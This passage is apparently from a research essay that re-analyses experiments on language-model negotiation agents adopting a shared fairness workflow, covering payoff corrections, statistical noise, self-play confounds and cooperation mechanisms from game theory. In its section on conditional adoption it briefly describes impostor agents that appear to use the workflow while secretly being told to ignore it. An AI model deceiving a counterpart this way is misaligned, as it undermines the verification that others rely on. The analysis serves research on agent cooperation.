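| **Alice doesn't** | 6.39, 5.70 | 5.55, 5.57 |

Alice should still refuse the tool whatever Bob does, but Bob's best choice now depends on Alice's. Bob does better without the tool if Alice uses it (6.57 against 6.16), but slightly better with it if Alice refuses (5.70 against 5.57). With the misprinted 5.07 in place of 5.70, Bob would have lost half a point by adopting the tool when Alice refuses, which is why Hua and colleagues concluded that both agents refuse.

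On the corrected figures, the only equilibrium is for Alice to refuse the tool and Bob to adopt it, and both earn more there than if both refused.

Hua and colleagues call Sonnet's situation a classic Prisoner's Dilemma and suggest remedies such as enforceable agreements or tit-for-tat, where each agent copies what the other did last time. In the corrected matrix, these remedies would recover nothing, because the pair already earns 12.09 in equilibrium, almost the same as when both use the tool. Forcing Alice to use the tool would just move about half a point from her to Bob.

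There are other slips in the paper, none of which changes anybody's best choice:

- The matrix gives Alice 5.82 when both Sonnet agents use the tool, but the results table has 5.93.
- The cell for two unaided Opus agents repeats GPT-4o's 2.80 and 4.38. It should be 2.68 and 3.02, and the paper's own discussion of Opus uses those numbers.
- The text gives two Sonnet users a combined 12.48 points, which is the best possible total and not what Sonnet achieved.
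- When only Alice uses the tool, Opus's two scores add up to 10.62, but the printed total is 10.52. Bob's 5.53 is probably a misprint for 5.43. (The calculations below keep 5.53, and the difference is too small to matter.)

Hua and colleagues also make a mistake about GPT-4o when they say at one point that using the workflow is dominant for both agents. It isn't dominant for Bob, who gets 4.14 with the workflow and 4.38 without it when Alice doesn't use it. Their equilibrium is still right, because Alice uses the workflow whatever Bob does. Bob then gets 6.25 by using it too and 6.18 by refusing, a difference of about three points in total over 44 negotiations.

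### Averaging over the two seats

"Alice" is just the name that Hua and colleagues gave to the first agent in their code. A company choosing a procedure for its agent usually can't count on always having the same seat, so it needs to know how the tool does on average across both. For example, Sonnet earned 4.88 as a lone user in Alice's seat and 5.70 in Bob's, so its S is 5.29. The four payoffs of the adoption game then come out as follows:

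| | R (both use) | T (non-user against user) | S (user against non-user) | P (neither uses) | R − T | S − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 6.05 | 6.48 | 5.29 | 5.56 | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| **GPT-4o** | 6.09 | 5.97 | 3.90 | 3.59 | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 6.16 | 5.20 | 4.83 | 2.85 | +0.96 | +1.98 |

With the correction, Sonnet's payoffs do form a Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S). Refusing is dominant, but two Sonnets each get half a point less when both refuse than when both adopt. For GPT-4o and Opus, adopting is dominant. Hua and colleagues' conclusion about all three models therefore still holds, provided that each agent has to make one choice for both seats.

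The dilemma disappears if Sonnet can choose whether to use the tool separately for each role. Two Sonnets that refuse the tool as Alice and adopt it as Bob average 6.05 points each, exactly what they would get by always using it. It is hard to see why the tool would help Bob, the second agent, but not Alice. Perhaps it helps to hear an offer before making one, but Bob gains only 0.13 points by adopting the tool, and that could easily be due to chance.

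### More deals, worse deals

An agent's average score can fall because it closes fewer deals or because it gets less from each one. Dividing each agent's average by the agreement rate gives its score per completed deal, which separates the two causes.

This works only if the published averages count each failed negotiation as 0, and they do. For two unaided Opus agents, Alice's average of 2.68 is 118 points divided by all 44 negotiations. It can't be an average over only their 21 deals, because no whole number of points divided by 21 gives 2.68.

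Lewis and colleagues reported average scores both per completed deal and over all negotiations, and the difference was large. Their basic model, trained to imitate human negotiators, averaged 6.2 points per deal against people and closed 76.5% of its negotiations. A tougher version, which was also trained to score points and planned ahead, averaged 8.0 points per deal but closed only 57.2%. Over all negotiations, the tougher version averaged 4.6 points and the basic model 4.7.

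For the 2024 models, the most useful comparison is between S and P, since both involve an opponent without the tool. The change from P to S has two parts. The gain from extra deals is the rise in the agreement rate times the average score per deal. The loss from worse deals is the fall in the score per deal times the average agreement rate. (Both averages are taken over the two situations, so that the parts add up.)

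| | Agreement rate, without and with the tool | Own score per deal, without and with | From extra deals | From worse deals | S − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 95%, 99% | 5.8, 5.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | 64%, 82% | 5.6, 4.8 | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 48%, 85% | 6.0, 5.7 | +2.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 |

All three models got worse deals when they used the tool against an opponent without it. Using it lowered the payoff per deal by about 0.5 points for Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for Opus. GPT-4o was the most exploited, if being exploited means conceding more in each deal.

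Ranking the models by the gap between the non-user's and user's payoffs in mixed pairs gives the same order. With GPT-4o, the non-user earned 7.3 points per deal and the user 4.8. The figures were 6.6 and 5.4 for Sonnet, and 6.1 and 5.7 for Opus.

Sonnet stands out for how little it gained in return. Only two of its negotiations had failed without the tool, so even closing every deal could have added less than 0.3 points to its average. Any larger loss per deal was bound to make the tool a bad choice against a non-user. Opus could have lost far more per deal. At the agreement rate it reached with the tool, its score per deal could have dropped from 6.0 to about 3.3 before it would have been better off without it.

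The agreement rate also helps explain the other column of the adoption game, where the opponent uses the tool. A GPT-4o agent that refused the tool got 7.3 points per deal, compared with 6.1 if it adopted. But it closed only 82% of its negotiations, while two users closed all of theirs, so it averaged less per negotiation than it would have by adopting. Sonnet without the tool closed 99% of its negotiations against users, so it could bargain harder than a user and lose very few deals.

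#### Were the extra deals just harder?

The scores per deal don't all cover the same cases. If an agent closes mainly easier cases on its own, and the tool helps it close some harder ones too, its average score per deal will fall even if it concedes nothing extra in the cases it would have closed anyway.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters by assuming that the tool left the original deals unchanged and calculating what the extra deals would have had to be worth. Each model has 88 scores with the tool and 88 without, counting both seats.

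Opus had 33 more scores from completed deals with the tool than without it. These extra scores would explain the whole drop in its score per deal if they averaged 5.3 points, which is plausible for harder cases. So Opus may not have been exploited at all when it was the tool's only user.

If harder cases explained the lower scores, GPT-4o's 16 additional closed cases would have had to average 1.7 points, which seems too low for an agent that is supposed to look for fair divisions. Sonnet's three additional cases would have had to average about minus 8, which is impossible because the lowest possible score is 0. Harder cases therefore can't explain Sonnet's loss, although luck still could. A better check would be to compare scores only on the cases that closed both with and without the tool.

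### How much could be luck

Sonnet's corrected equilibrium depends on Bob preferring a payoff of 5.70 to one of 5.57, a difference of about six points in total over 44 negotiations. If two unaided Sonnets had reached a deal in one of their two failed negotiations, and Bob had got its usual share, the difference would have nearly disappeared.

The result tables have no standard errors, which would show how far an average might move by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting them for the difference between two models whenever both answer the same questions. The same applies here, where one model bargains over the same cases with and without a tool. If s is the standard deviation of the scores in each condition, N is the number of cases, and ρ is the correlation between the scores that the agent gets on the same case in the two conditions, the standard error of the difference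 is

s × √(2(1 − ρ) / N)

Pairing the cases helps when ρ is positive, because a case that is hard for Bob in one condition is then usually hard for him in the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out.

Neither s nor ρ is in the paper, so the following is only an illustration. Suppose Sonnet's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, which would put most of them between about 4 and 8. With 44 cases, the standard error is 0.43 if ρ is 0 and 0.30 if ρ is 0.5. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before researchers treat it as more than chance. Here are the four comparisons in Sonnet's matrix, using the more generous 0.30:

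| Seat | Opponent | Effect of using the tool | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | User | −0.46 | 1.5 |
| Alice | Non-user | −0.67 | 2.2 |
| Bob | User | −0.41 | 1.4 |
| Bob | Non-user | +0.13 | 0.4 |

Only one of the four passes the usual threshold, and at 0.43 it wouldn't either. The 0.13 that decides Bob's choice is much too small to pass. It would be twice its standard error, with 44 cases and a ρ of 0.5, only if Sonnet's scores had a standard deviation of less than half a point, in a game scored in whole points from 0 to 10. The corrected matrix is the right one to use, but its equilibrium, in which exactly one Sonnet adopts the tool, deserves little weight.

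The average of the four effects is more informative than any single one because some of the luck evens out. Using the tool lowered Sonnet's payoff by 0.35 points on average. If the four comparisons are independent, the standard error is about 0.21 with no correlation within each comparison and 0.15 with a correlation of 0.5, so the loss is between 1.6 and 2.3 standard errors. The tool probably did lower Sonnet's payoff, but this is weak evidence for a general rule about skilled agents.

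The scores for GPT-4o and Opus must be more spread out, since a failed negotiation gives both sides 0. If completed deals still vary by about 2 points, the standard error of S − P is roughly half a point for each model. Opus's gain of 1.98 would be about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's gain of 0.31 would be less than one standard error, and its R − T of 0.12 is smaller still.

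GPT-4o's results at two temperature settings are another reason for caution. In the tables of Hua and colleagues, individual averages differed by up to 0.9 points between the two settings. The temperature itself may have caused some of that, but the largest difference is several times the gap that makes adoption dominant for GPT-4o.

#### Running the same cases again

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise in evaluation scores. Prediction noise arises because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have given a different result. Running the same questions many times and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

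Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two kinds of noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a 164-question programming test, two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by about 11 percentage points to pass the usual threshold in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

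Negotiations may be noisier than programming questions, because two models respond to each other and one odd remark can change the rest of the conversation. If so, repeating each of the 44 negotiations 10 or 20 times would be an easy improvement. With single runs and the assumptions above, it would take about 950 cases to make a 0.13-point difference twice its standard error. That could be feasible, since the full dataset of Lewis and colleagues contains 2,236 different scenarios.

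Even with repeated runs, the test cases may not be independent. The 526 test dialogues that Hua and colleagues ranked come from only 252 scenarios, because several pairs of people often played the same one. The difficulty ranking depends only on the players' values, so dialogues from the same scenario get the same rank. Unless Hua and colleagues removed the repeats, their 50 hardest cases probably include some scenarios more than once, and 44 cases would then carry less information than 44 different scenarios. For questions that come in related groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group.

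The contrast between Opus and Sonnet is large enough to hold despite most of these doubts. Against an opponent without the tool, using it raised Opus's average by 1.98 points and lowered Sonnet's by 0.27. On the assumptions above, the difference of 2.25 points is about four times its standard error. GPT-4o falls between them, but its result is too uncertain to group it with either.

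## Is the bargainer's skill the cause?

The workflow seemed to hurt only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had negotiated best without it. Either Sonnet's own skill or its opponent's could explain the loss, because all the tests were self-play. A model using the workflow always faced another copy of the same model, so a more skilled adopter also had a more skilled opponent.

### Two skills that rise together

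Here are two invented sets of numbers for how many points an agent gains by adopting the tool when its opponent doesn't have it:

| Adopter | Opponent | If only the adopter's skill matters | If only the opponent's skill matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | +2 | +2 |
| Weak | Strong | +2 | −0.3 |
| Strong | Weak | −0.3 | +2 |
| Strong | Strong | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Self-play covers only the top and bottom rows, where the two columns agree. In the middle rows, the columns lead to opposite advice. If the adopter's skill matters, a strong agent should refuse the tool against any opponent. If the opponent's skill matters, every agent should use the tool against weak opponents and refuse it against strong ones.

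A real example shows how misleading self-play can be. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, and the two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. In one part of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini bargained with each other in both roles. The buyer's average share of the gains was:

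| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 is the better buyer against either seller. But in self-play, GPT-5.2 buyers get 37.9% and GPT-5-mini buyers get 41.9%, so comparing only self-play results would make the weaker model look like the better buyer. Replacing both GPT-5-minis with GPT-5.2s lowers the buyer's share by 4 points, because the stronger seller reduces it by 6.7 points and the stronger buyer raises it by only 2.7.

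The estimate of the tool's effect is somewhat less prone to this mistake because it compares two payoffs earned against the same opponent. If a strong opponent takes an extra point from everyone, S and P both fall by a point and S − P stays the same. Sonnet's opponent can therefore explain Sonnet's loss only if it took more when Sonnet had the tool than it would have taken otherwise. This is plausible, since a good negotiator may know how to profit from someone seeking a fair division, but we can't tell from the mixed pairs whether it happened.

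### Three models and one shared number

Even without this problem, three models are too few to establish a trend. Ranking them by unaided score gives Sonnet, GPT-4o and Opus, and ranking them by how much they gained from using the tool against a non-user reverses that order. If skill were unrelated to the gains and every order were equally likely, this reversal would still happen one time in six.

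The reversal also comes partly from how skill and gain are calculated. Skill is measured by P, the unaided score, and the tool's effect by S − P, so for a given S, a higher P means both more measured skill and a smaller gain. Suppose all three models had scored 4.67 points as lone users, the average of their actual scores. The gains would then have been −0.89 for Sonnet, +1.08 for GPT-4o and +1.82 for Opus, the same order as the actual gains.

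Some of this pattern is real, because an agent that already does well has less to gain. But luck also produces it. If a model happened to do well in its 44 unaided negotiations, it looks more skilled than it is, and the tool's effect on it looks worse than it really is. Ranking the models on a separate set of cases is an easy remedy.

R − T, the comparison against an opponent with the tool, is also highest for Opus and lowest for Sonnet. Because it doesn't contain P, it is better evidence that skill is the cause. But it still comes from three models, and the opponent again changes along with the adopter.

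### When capability varies

Zhang and colleagues varied capability much more widely, in over 5,000 games. Their agents divided items, bargained over treaties, or decided together which public projects to fund. The researchers measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

More capable agents increased the joint gains and also took more from weaker opponents. Zhang and colleagues (April 2026 version) judged how much was too much by comparing the results with fair baselines. For items and treaties, they used the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. For the public projects, they used a rule that charges each agent according to how much it benefits.

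That version reports the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, but the later workshop abstract describes treaty bargaining as the game least affected by gaps in capability. This conflict doesn't extend to the results for dividing items, the game most like books, hats and balls. Zhang and colleagues also found limits to the trend. More capability didn't always help when competition was intense, and giving a model more time to think didn't reliably improve its bargaining.

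None of this involves a shared tool, but it complicates the advice for a strong agent that expects to meet weak ones. When using the tool, such an agent might keep more of its points against a weak opponent than against an equal. But it could also lose the most by using the tool then, because without it the agent could take more than a fair share, which the workflow's fairness rule prohibits. On the other hand, weak opponents like Opus often fail to reach a deal, and the tool helps them reach one. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

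Capability played a smaller role in deciding who gained in the supply-contract negotiations. These used nine models: a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Capability clearly affected how much value a pair created. Flagships captured 98.9% of the possible gains, compared with 91.0% for the baseline models. Capability also affected how often a contract lost money for one side, which happened in 19.2% of the baseline models' negotiations and none of the flagships'.

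The split depended more on which company made the model. In self-play, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was the extreme case at 91.4%. This could mean it was a very good buyer or a very weak seller. When it bargained with the other two flagships, its share as a buyer fell to about 60%, and as a seller it kept only 27.3%, the lowest of the three. Most of its apparent strength as a buyer in self-play therefore came from having a weak seller as its opponent.

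Anthropic made both Sonnet and Opus, so differences between companies can't easily explain the contrast between the two models. Such differences could explain why GPT-4o's results don't fall neatly between theirs. As a lone user, GPT-4o earned less than either Claude model and gave up the most per deal, even though its unaided score was higher than Opus's.

The largest influence on the split was a number in the prompt. Each agent's instructions gave a patience value for both sides. At 0.9, a deal loses a tenth of its value with every round of delay, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the gains when only the seller was in a hurry and about 26% when only the buyer was. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* attributes 90% of the explained variation in self-play shares to patience and 8% to capability. (All the factors in the design together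 explained only about 15% of the variation, so patience accounts for roughly 14% of the total.)

Eagerness to finish might also explain the results for the mixed pairs. The workflow made negotiations much shorter when both sides used it. If its instructions also made a lone user more eager to finish, that user might have conceded more for that reason, regardless of its skill or what the fairness rule required. The game of books, hats and balls had no penalty for delay, so an agent had no good reason to hurry.

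### A small model that out-bargains large ones

Studies of capability can only answer a question about bargaining skill if the two go together, and the model with 30 billion parameters in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows how far apart they can be. It plays a buyer with a private budget, facing a seller with a private cost. When a deal is possible, its reward is

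(budget − price) / (budget − cost)

so it gets 1 for buying at cost and 0 for paying its whole budget. A failed negotiation also scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1.

The researchers trained the model on 802 real products and tested it on 128 others:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 73% | 10.4% |
| After training | 0.77 | 92% | 0.1% |
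| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 92% | 0.0% |

Before training, the model treated its budget as a target. With $56 to spend on a beauty product, it opened at $50 and agreed to pay $56 on its second turn. The trained version opened at $10 and closed at $30. Early in training, the model began making opening offers so low that sellers walked away. It then made more moderate offers, and returned to low ones once it had learned to keep the seller talking.

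The trained buyer's average reward was 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had never faced in training. A GPT-5.4 buyer averaged 0.18 against the same seller, even though it closed 91% of its negotiations and the trained buyer closed only 75%.

A ranking by general capability would put this model well below GPT-5.4, both before and after training. If the model then lost a lot by adopting a shared tool, researchers using that ranking would conclude that the tool had hurt a weak agent, when it had made an unusually good negotiator bargain like everyone else. Researchers therefore need to measure bargaining skill directly, by having each agent bargain without the tool.

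Even then, a single measure of skill may not be enough. The trained buyer only negotiated a price, so its results are weak evidence of how it would divide several items or how it would sell. Zhu and colleagues ranked 13 unaided models that negotiated with each other in PieArena. When a homeowner and a contractor haggled over a single price, GPT-5 came first and Claude Opus 4.5 came eleventh. In the scenarios with several terms, Claude Opus 4.5 came first and GPT-5 fourth, although the leaders were close together. We therefore need to specify what agents are skilled at before asking whether skilled agents should refuse a tool.

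### When the help varies

Other studies keep the model fixed and vary the help it gets. Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations suggest that more structure isn't always better. Among agents that knew each other's preferences, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20% when the agents had to use the give-and-ask template. With 100 negotiations in each condition, that difference could be chance, but efficiency didn't improve either. In one transcript, each side proposed a sensible exchange, but the two proposals interfered with each other.

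Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, compared three strengths of help. Their test, AgenticPay, has agents agree on prices and other terms for shopping, taxi rides, food delivery and flats. The score runs up to 100 and is highest when the two sides quickly find the best possible deal and share the gains equally. On 32 tasks, the model Qwen3-VL-32B scored:

| Help | Score |
|---|---|
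| No notes on the opponent | 20.3 |
| Private notes on the opponent's limits and tactics before each message | 24.5 |
| The notes, plus simulations of how the opponent might respond | 25.9 |

The gain from taking notes looks real, because removing them also lowered the score by about 5 points on the full set of 160 tasks. Simulation added only 1.4 more points, which is less than the same model's score varied between repeated runs of the full set.

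Neither study tests tool adoption across a range of skill levels. In the car negotiations, both sides had the template or neither did. In AgenticPay, the same model played both roles with the same help, and the score measures how good the deal was for both sides together. So these results are evidence about R and P, the payoffs when both agents use a tool and when neither does, but not about what happens when only one agent uses it.

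PieArena covers a wide range of skill, though again without mixed pairs of models, and the harness had varied effects on the gaps between them. In the price scenario, GPT-5's estimated lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash halved when every model had the harness. In the scenarios with several terms, GPT-5 had almost no lead without the harness and a clear one with it. In one of these scenarios, a job offer, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to eighth with the harness. That drop would fit the skill explanation, but Zhu and colleagues also gave the harness to Opus's rivals, so Opus may have fallen only because they improved more.

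An experiment on patience in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* is the closest thing to a mixed-pair test with more models. The researchers varied one side's patience value and kept the other's at 0.9, with the same model in both roles, to test whether a patient company would do better by giving its agent a value lower than the true one. For all nine models, sellers did best on average with the true value. Buyers did best with the true value for GPT-5.2 and all three Google models, but with a lower one for the other five, including Qwen3-Max. Lowering the buyer's value therefore helped one flagship model and hurt two others. This experiment also used self-play, and patience is much simpler than a negotiation procedure, but across the nine models the effect correlates with the model's developer at least as closely as with its capability.

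Help can also harm a capable model even when no opponent exploits it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI systems built scaffolds (instructions and code wrapped around a model) to help the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on tests of reasoning about what other people think. The scaffolds improved its score in all 72 runs. The paper's advice for stronger models is more cautious, because they have fewer errors to fix and a scaffold can disrupt what they already do correctly. The workflow may have disrupted Sonnet in a similar way, but it can't have made Sonnet a worse negotiator in general, because two Sonnets with the workflow did better than two without it.

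### An experiment that could decide

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to independently vary the adopter's skill, the opponent's skill, which sides use the tool, and whether a non-user knows how the tool works.

Suppose an experiment uses four agents of different skill and pairs each with every agent, including a copy of itself, in both seats, for 16 pairings. Each pairing bargains with the tool on neither side, on both sides, and on each side alone. The two one-sided versions run twice, once with an ordinary non-user and once with a non-user that has read the procedure and practised against it. This gives 96 conditions. With the 44 cases from the 2024 experiment and ten repetitions of each, that makes 42,240 negotiations, far fewer than Vaccaro and colleagues ran.

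The cross-play by Smithline and colleagues already shows how to compare many agents this way, but finding agents that differ in bargaining skill and little else is harder. Researchers could save copies of one model at several stages of negotiation training, rank them on separate cases, and use them as the four agents. They would have to check that the later copies still follow the tool's instructions, because training might have made their own habits hard to override.

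The three views predict different results for an agent that adopts the tool against a non-user:

| | A better adopter meets the same opponent | The same adopter meets a better opponent | The opponent has studied the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill is the cause** | The benefit shrinks and becomes a loss for the best adopters | Less change than from a better adopter | Skilled adopters lose more |
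| **The fairness rule is the cause** | The loss per deal stays about the same | The loss per deal may grow | The loss per deal grows, because bluffing is easier |
| **The tool protects its users** | The benefit shrinks but doesn't become a loss | The benefit grows | Little change |

On all three views, weak adopters should gain more overall, because the tool helps them close deals they would otherwise have lost. A benefit that shrinks as skill rises is therefore not enough to show that skill is the cause. The best adopters would have to end up worse off with the tool, against weak opponents as well as strong ones. Researchers could also test the fairness rule by adding a version of the workflow without its envy-free condition.

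The tool could also hurt every agent that faces a strong opponent and help every agent that faces a weak one. A company deciding whether to adopt it would then need to know more about its agent's likely opponents than about its own agent.

A much smaller test would still be informative. One strong model and one weak one would bargain with each other under three conditions, with the tool given to neither, only to the strong model, or only to the weak one. Running all 44 cases with each model in each seat would take 264 negotiations and fill in the two middle rows that self-play leaves empty. The code that Hua and colleagues released would need only one new option, a separate choice of model for each agent.

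## Can adoption be made safe?

Two agents that both use the workflow do well, but a lone user usually earns less than its opponent. The obvious precaution is conditional adoption, in which an agent uses the workflow only if the other side verifiably uses it too, and otherwise bargains as usual. In the adoption game, this rules out pairs with only one user, so the agent gets either R (what two users earn) or P (what two non-users earn), but never S (what a lone user earns).

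### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how computer programs can make such a condition binding. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose both players submit this one:

if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect

The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it back to 1984.

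Take any Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S) and count using the tool as cooperation. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Against the copy-checker | Against "always use" | Against "never use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-checker** | R | T | P |
| **Always use** | S | R | S |
| **Never use** | P | T | P |

Against the copy-checker, an identical program earns R. Any other program makes the copy-checker defect and so earns at most P, which is less than R. Two copy-checkers are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate even though they play only once.

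The copy-checker never does worse than "never use" in this table, so an agent that would otherwise refuse the tool risks nothing by submitting the copy-checker instead. But both agents refusing is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, so the tool may go unused even when adopting it is safe.

Comparing code is also a crude test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this with programs that act on what they can prove about each other's behaviour. These programs can cooperate without having the same code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects.

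Language models are harder to inspect. Two agents can have the same workflow in their prompts and still behave differently. An operator could also show the other side the workflow while secretly telling its own agent to ignore it. A reliable inspection would have to cover the model, the whole prompt and any software that can alter the messages, and confirm that the inspected agent is the one bargaining. Current standards don't provide this. Albayaydh and Zhao note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) that under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent sees another agent's messages but never its internal state.

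Even a perfect inspection of the procedure would miss false inputs. Two agents could run identical code while one owner lies to its agent about the owner's goals, like the firm that understated its costs in Kolumbus and Nisan's example.

An imperfect check may still be good enough. Suppose an impostor earns T if it slips through, and P if the other side catches it and refuses to use the tool. If the check catches a share c of impostors, honest use pays better than faking when

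c > (T − R) / (T − P)

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's payoffs, averaged over the two seats, this comes to about 47%. The payoffs are too noisy for that figure to be precise, but they suggest that the check could discourage faking even if it missed many impostors.

### Improving the result without agreeing on it

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs that read each other can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the game of books, hats and balls, that minimum is 0, so nearly every division qualifies, including both the 10–4 and the 3–10 split of the pool with one hat. The two sides therefore still have to bargain over which deal to enforce.

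Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, avoid this problem by looking for changes that leave nobody worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. In their main example, two countries have each sent a representative to decide whether to claim a desert with large oil reserves. Each can demand the desert or refrain:

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
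| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand it, they go to war. They could also leave their armies at home, but raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does.

Now suppose both governments publicly bind their representatives to come without an army, and tell them to treat a clash of demands as if each side still lost 3 points. The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1 point. Every other outcome stays the same. Each government's instructions apply only if the other government gives matching ones, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

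In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in one case out of 16, and each country averages 0.75 points. With the new instructions, each averages 1 point. The governments don't need to know these probabilities, only to assume that removing actions that are always worse doesn't change how the representatives play, and that the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way.

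Language models may violate both assumptions. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was always better but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A model might also demand the desert more often because a clash is now harmless. A country whose representative did not demand it could then get 0 instead of 1, and the improvement would no longer be safe.

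*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version that would suit a negotiation tool. The agents keep their usual ways of bargaining, and a "renegotiation" step replaces the result only if that result is wasteful. For example, two agents could bargain without the tool and turn to it only if they failed to agree. Agents that often fail to agree, like two unaided Opus agents, would have a lot to gain, and the tool couldn't worsen deals they had already closed.

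This also depends on the agents bargaining as they did before. If they know they will get a second chance after a failed negotiation, they may hold out for more in the first one. Oesterheld and Conitzer deal with this by telling the representatives to dislike a clash as much as before, but an operator might struggle to make a language model do so.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the players can verify after the game. Because negotiations leave a transcript, verification afterward might be easier to arrange than a full inspection beforehand.

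*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments. It illustrates one scheme with a version of the game of Chicken in which two drivers can each dare or swerve. If both dare, they get −9 each, and every other outcome is worth 6 points in total. Under the scheme, the drivers only write down their choices and commit to carrying out one of the 6-point outcomes whatever they write. They then pay each other so that each ends up with what the written choices would have earned.

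If both drivers write "dare", 24 points are left over, which they have promised to an outsider. An outsider who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance of this should be willing to pay up to two-thirds of a point for the promise. The drivers share that payment, so both gain no matter what they write. The scheme works only if selling the promise doesn't affect what they write.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games in each of seven sizes. Payments made safe improvements much more common in these games but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one. Payments can shift gains from one player to the other, so players who both want an improvement may still have to bargain over which one to choose.

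### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

CoopEval tests arrangements that don't require agents to read each other's code. Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four social dilemmas, with every model told to maximise its own points:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A public goods game for three players.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.
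- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both get the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less.

The models played against each other and against copies of themselves. In the scores below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually become more common.

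| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation** | Partners change every round, and players see their new partner's recent record | 0.32 | – |
| **Extended reputation** | Players also see the records of their partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
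| **Mediation** | Players can let a mediator with a public plan act for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can support full cooperation in equilibrium. In practice, repetition worked fairly well while partners stayed the same, but the score fell by almost half when partners changed every round, even though players could see each other's records. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. Hua and colleagues suggested tit-for-tat as a way for skilled agents to keep using the workflow, but these results make that strategy look unpromising in a market where agents rarely meet twice.

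Mediation is a form of conditional adoption. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator can commit to cooperating for both players if both delegate, and to defecting for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and neither player has to inspect the other. In CoopEval, the players proposed and voted on mediators. Four of the six models averaged between 0.76 and 0.87, but Qwen3-30B averaged 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.24. These two often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

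Contracts produced the highest average score but spread the gains less evenly. Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues remark that it could be overly nice under contracts. Its results varied widely from game to game, so the exact gap is uncertain, but contracts can move points from one player to another, so a model can lose out even when the group does well.

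The scores after selection are encouraging. They suggest that cooperative models can outcompete the others once these arrangements are in place. However, the simulation only changes how common each of the six models is, so none of them learns to cheat a mediator or write a misleading contract. Tewolde and colleagues also leave open how well the arrangements would work against fine-tuned or scaffolded agents, and an agent using a negotiation workflow is scaffolded.

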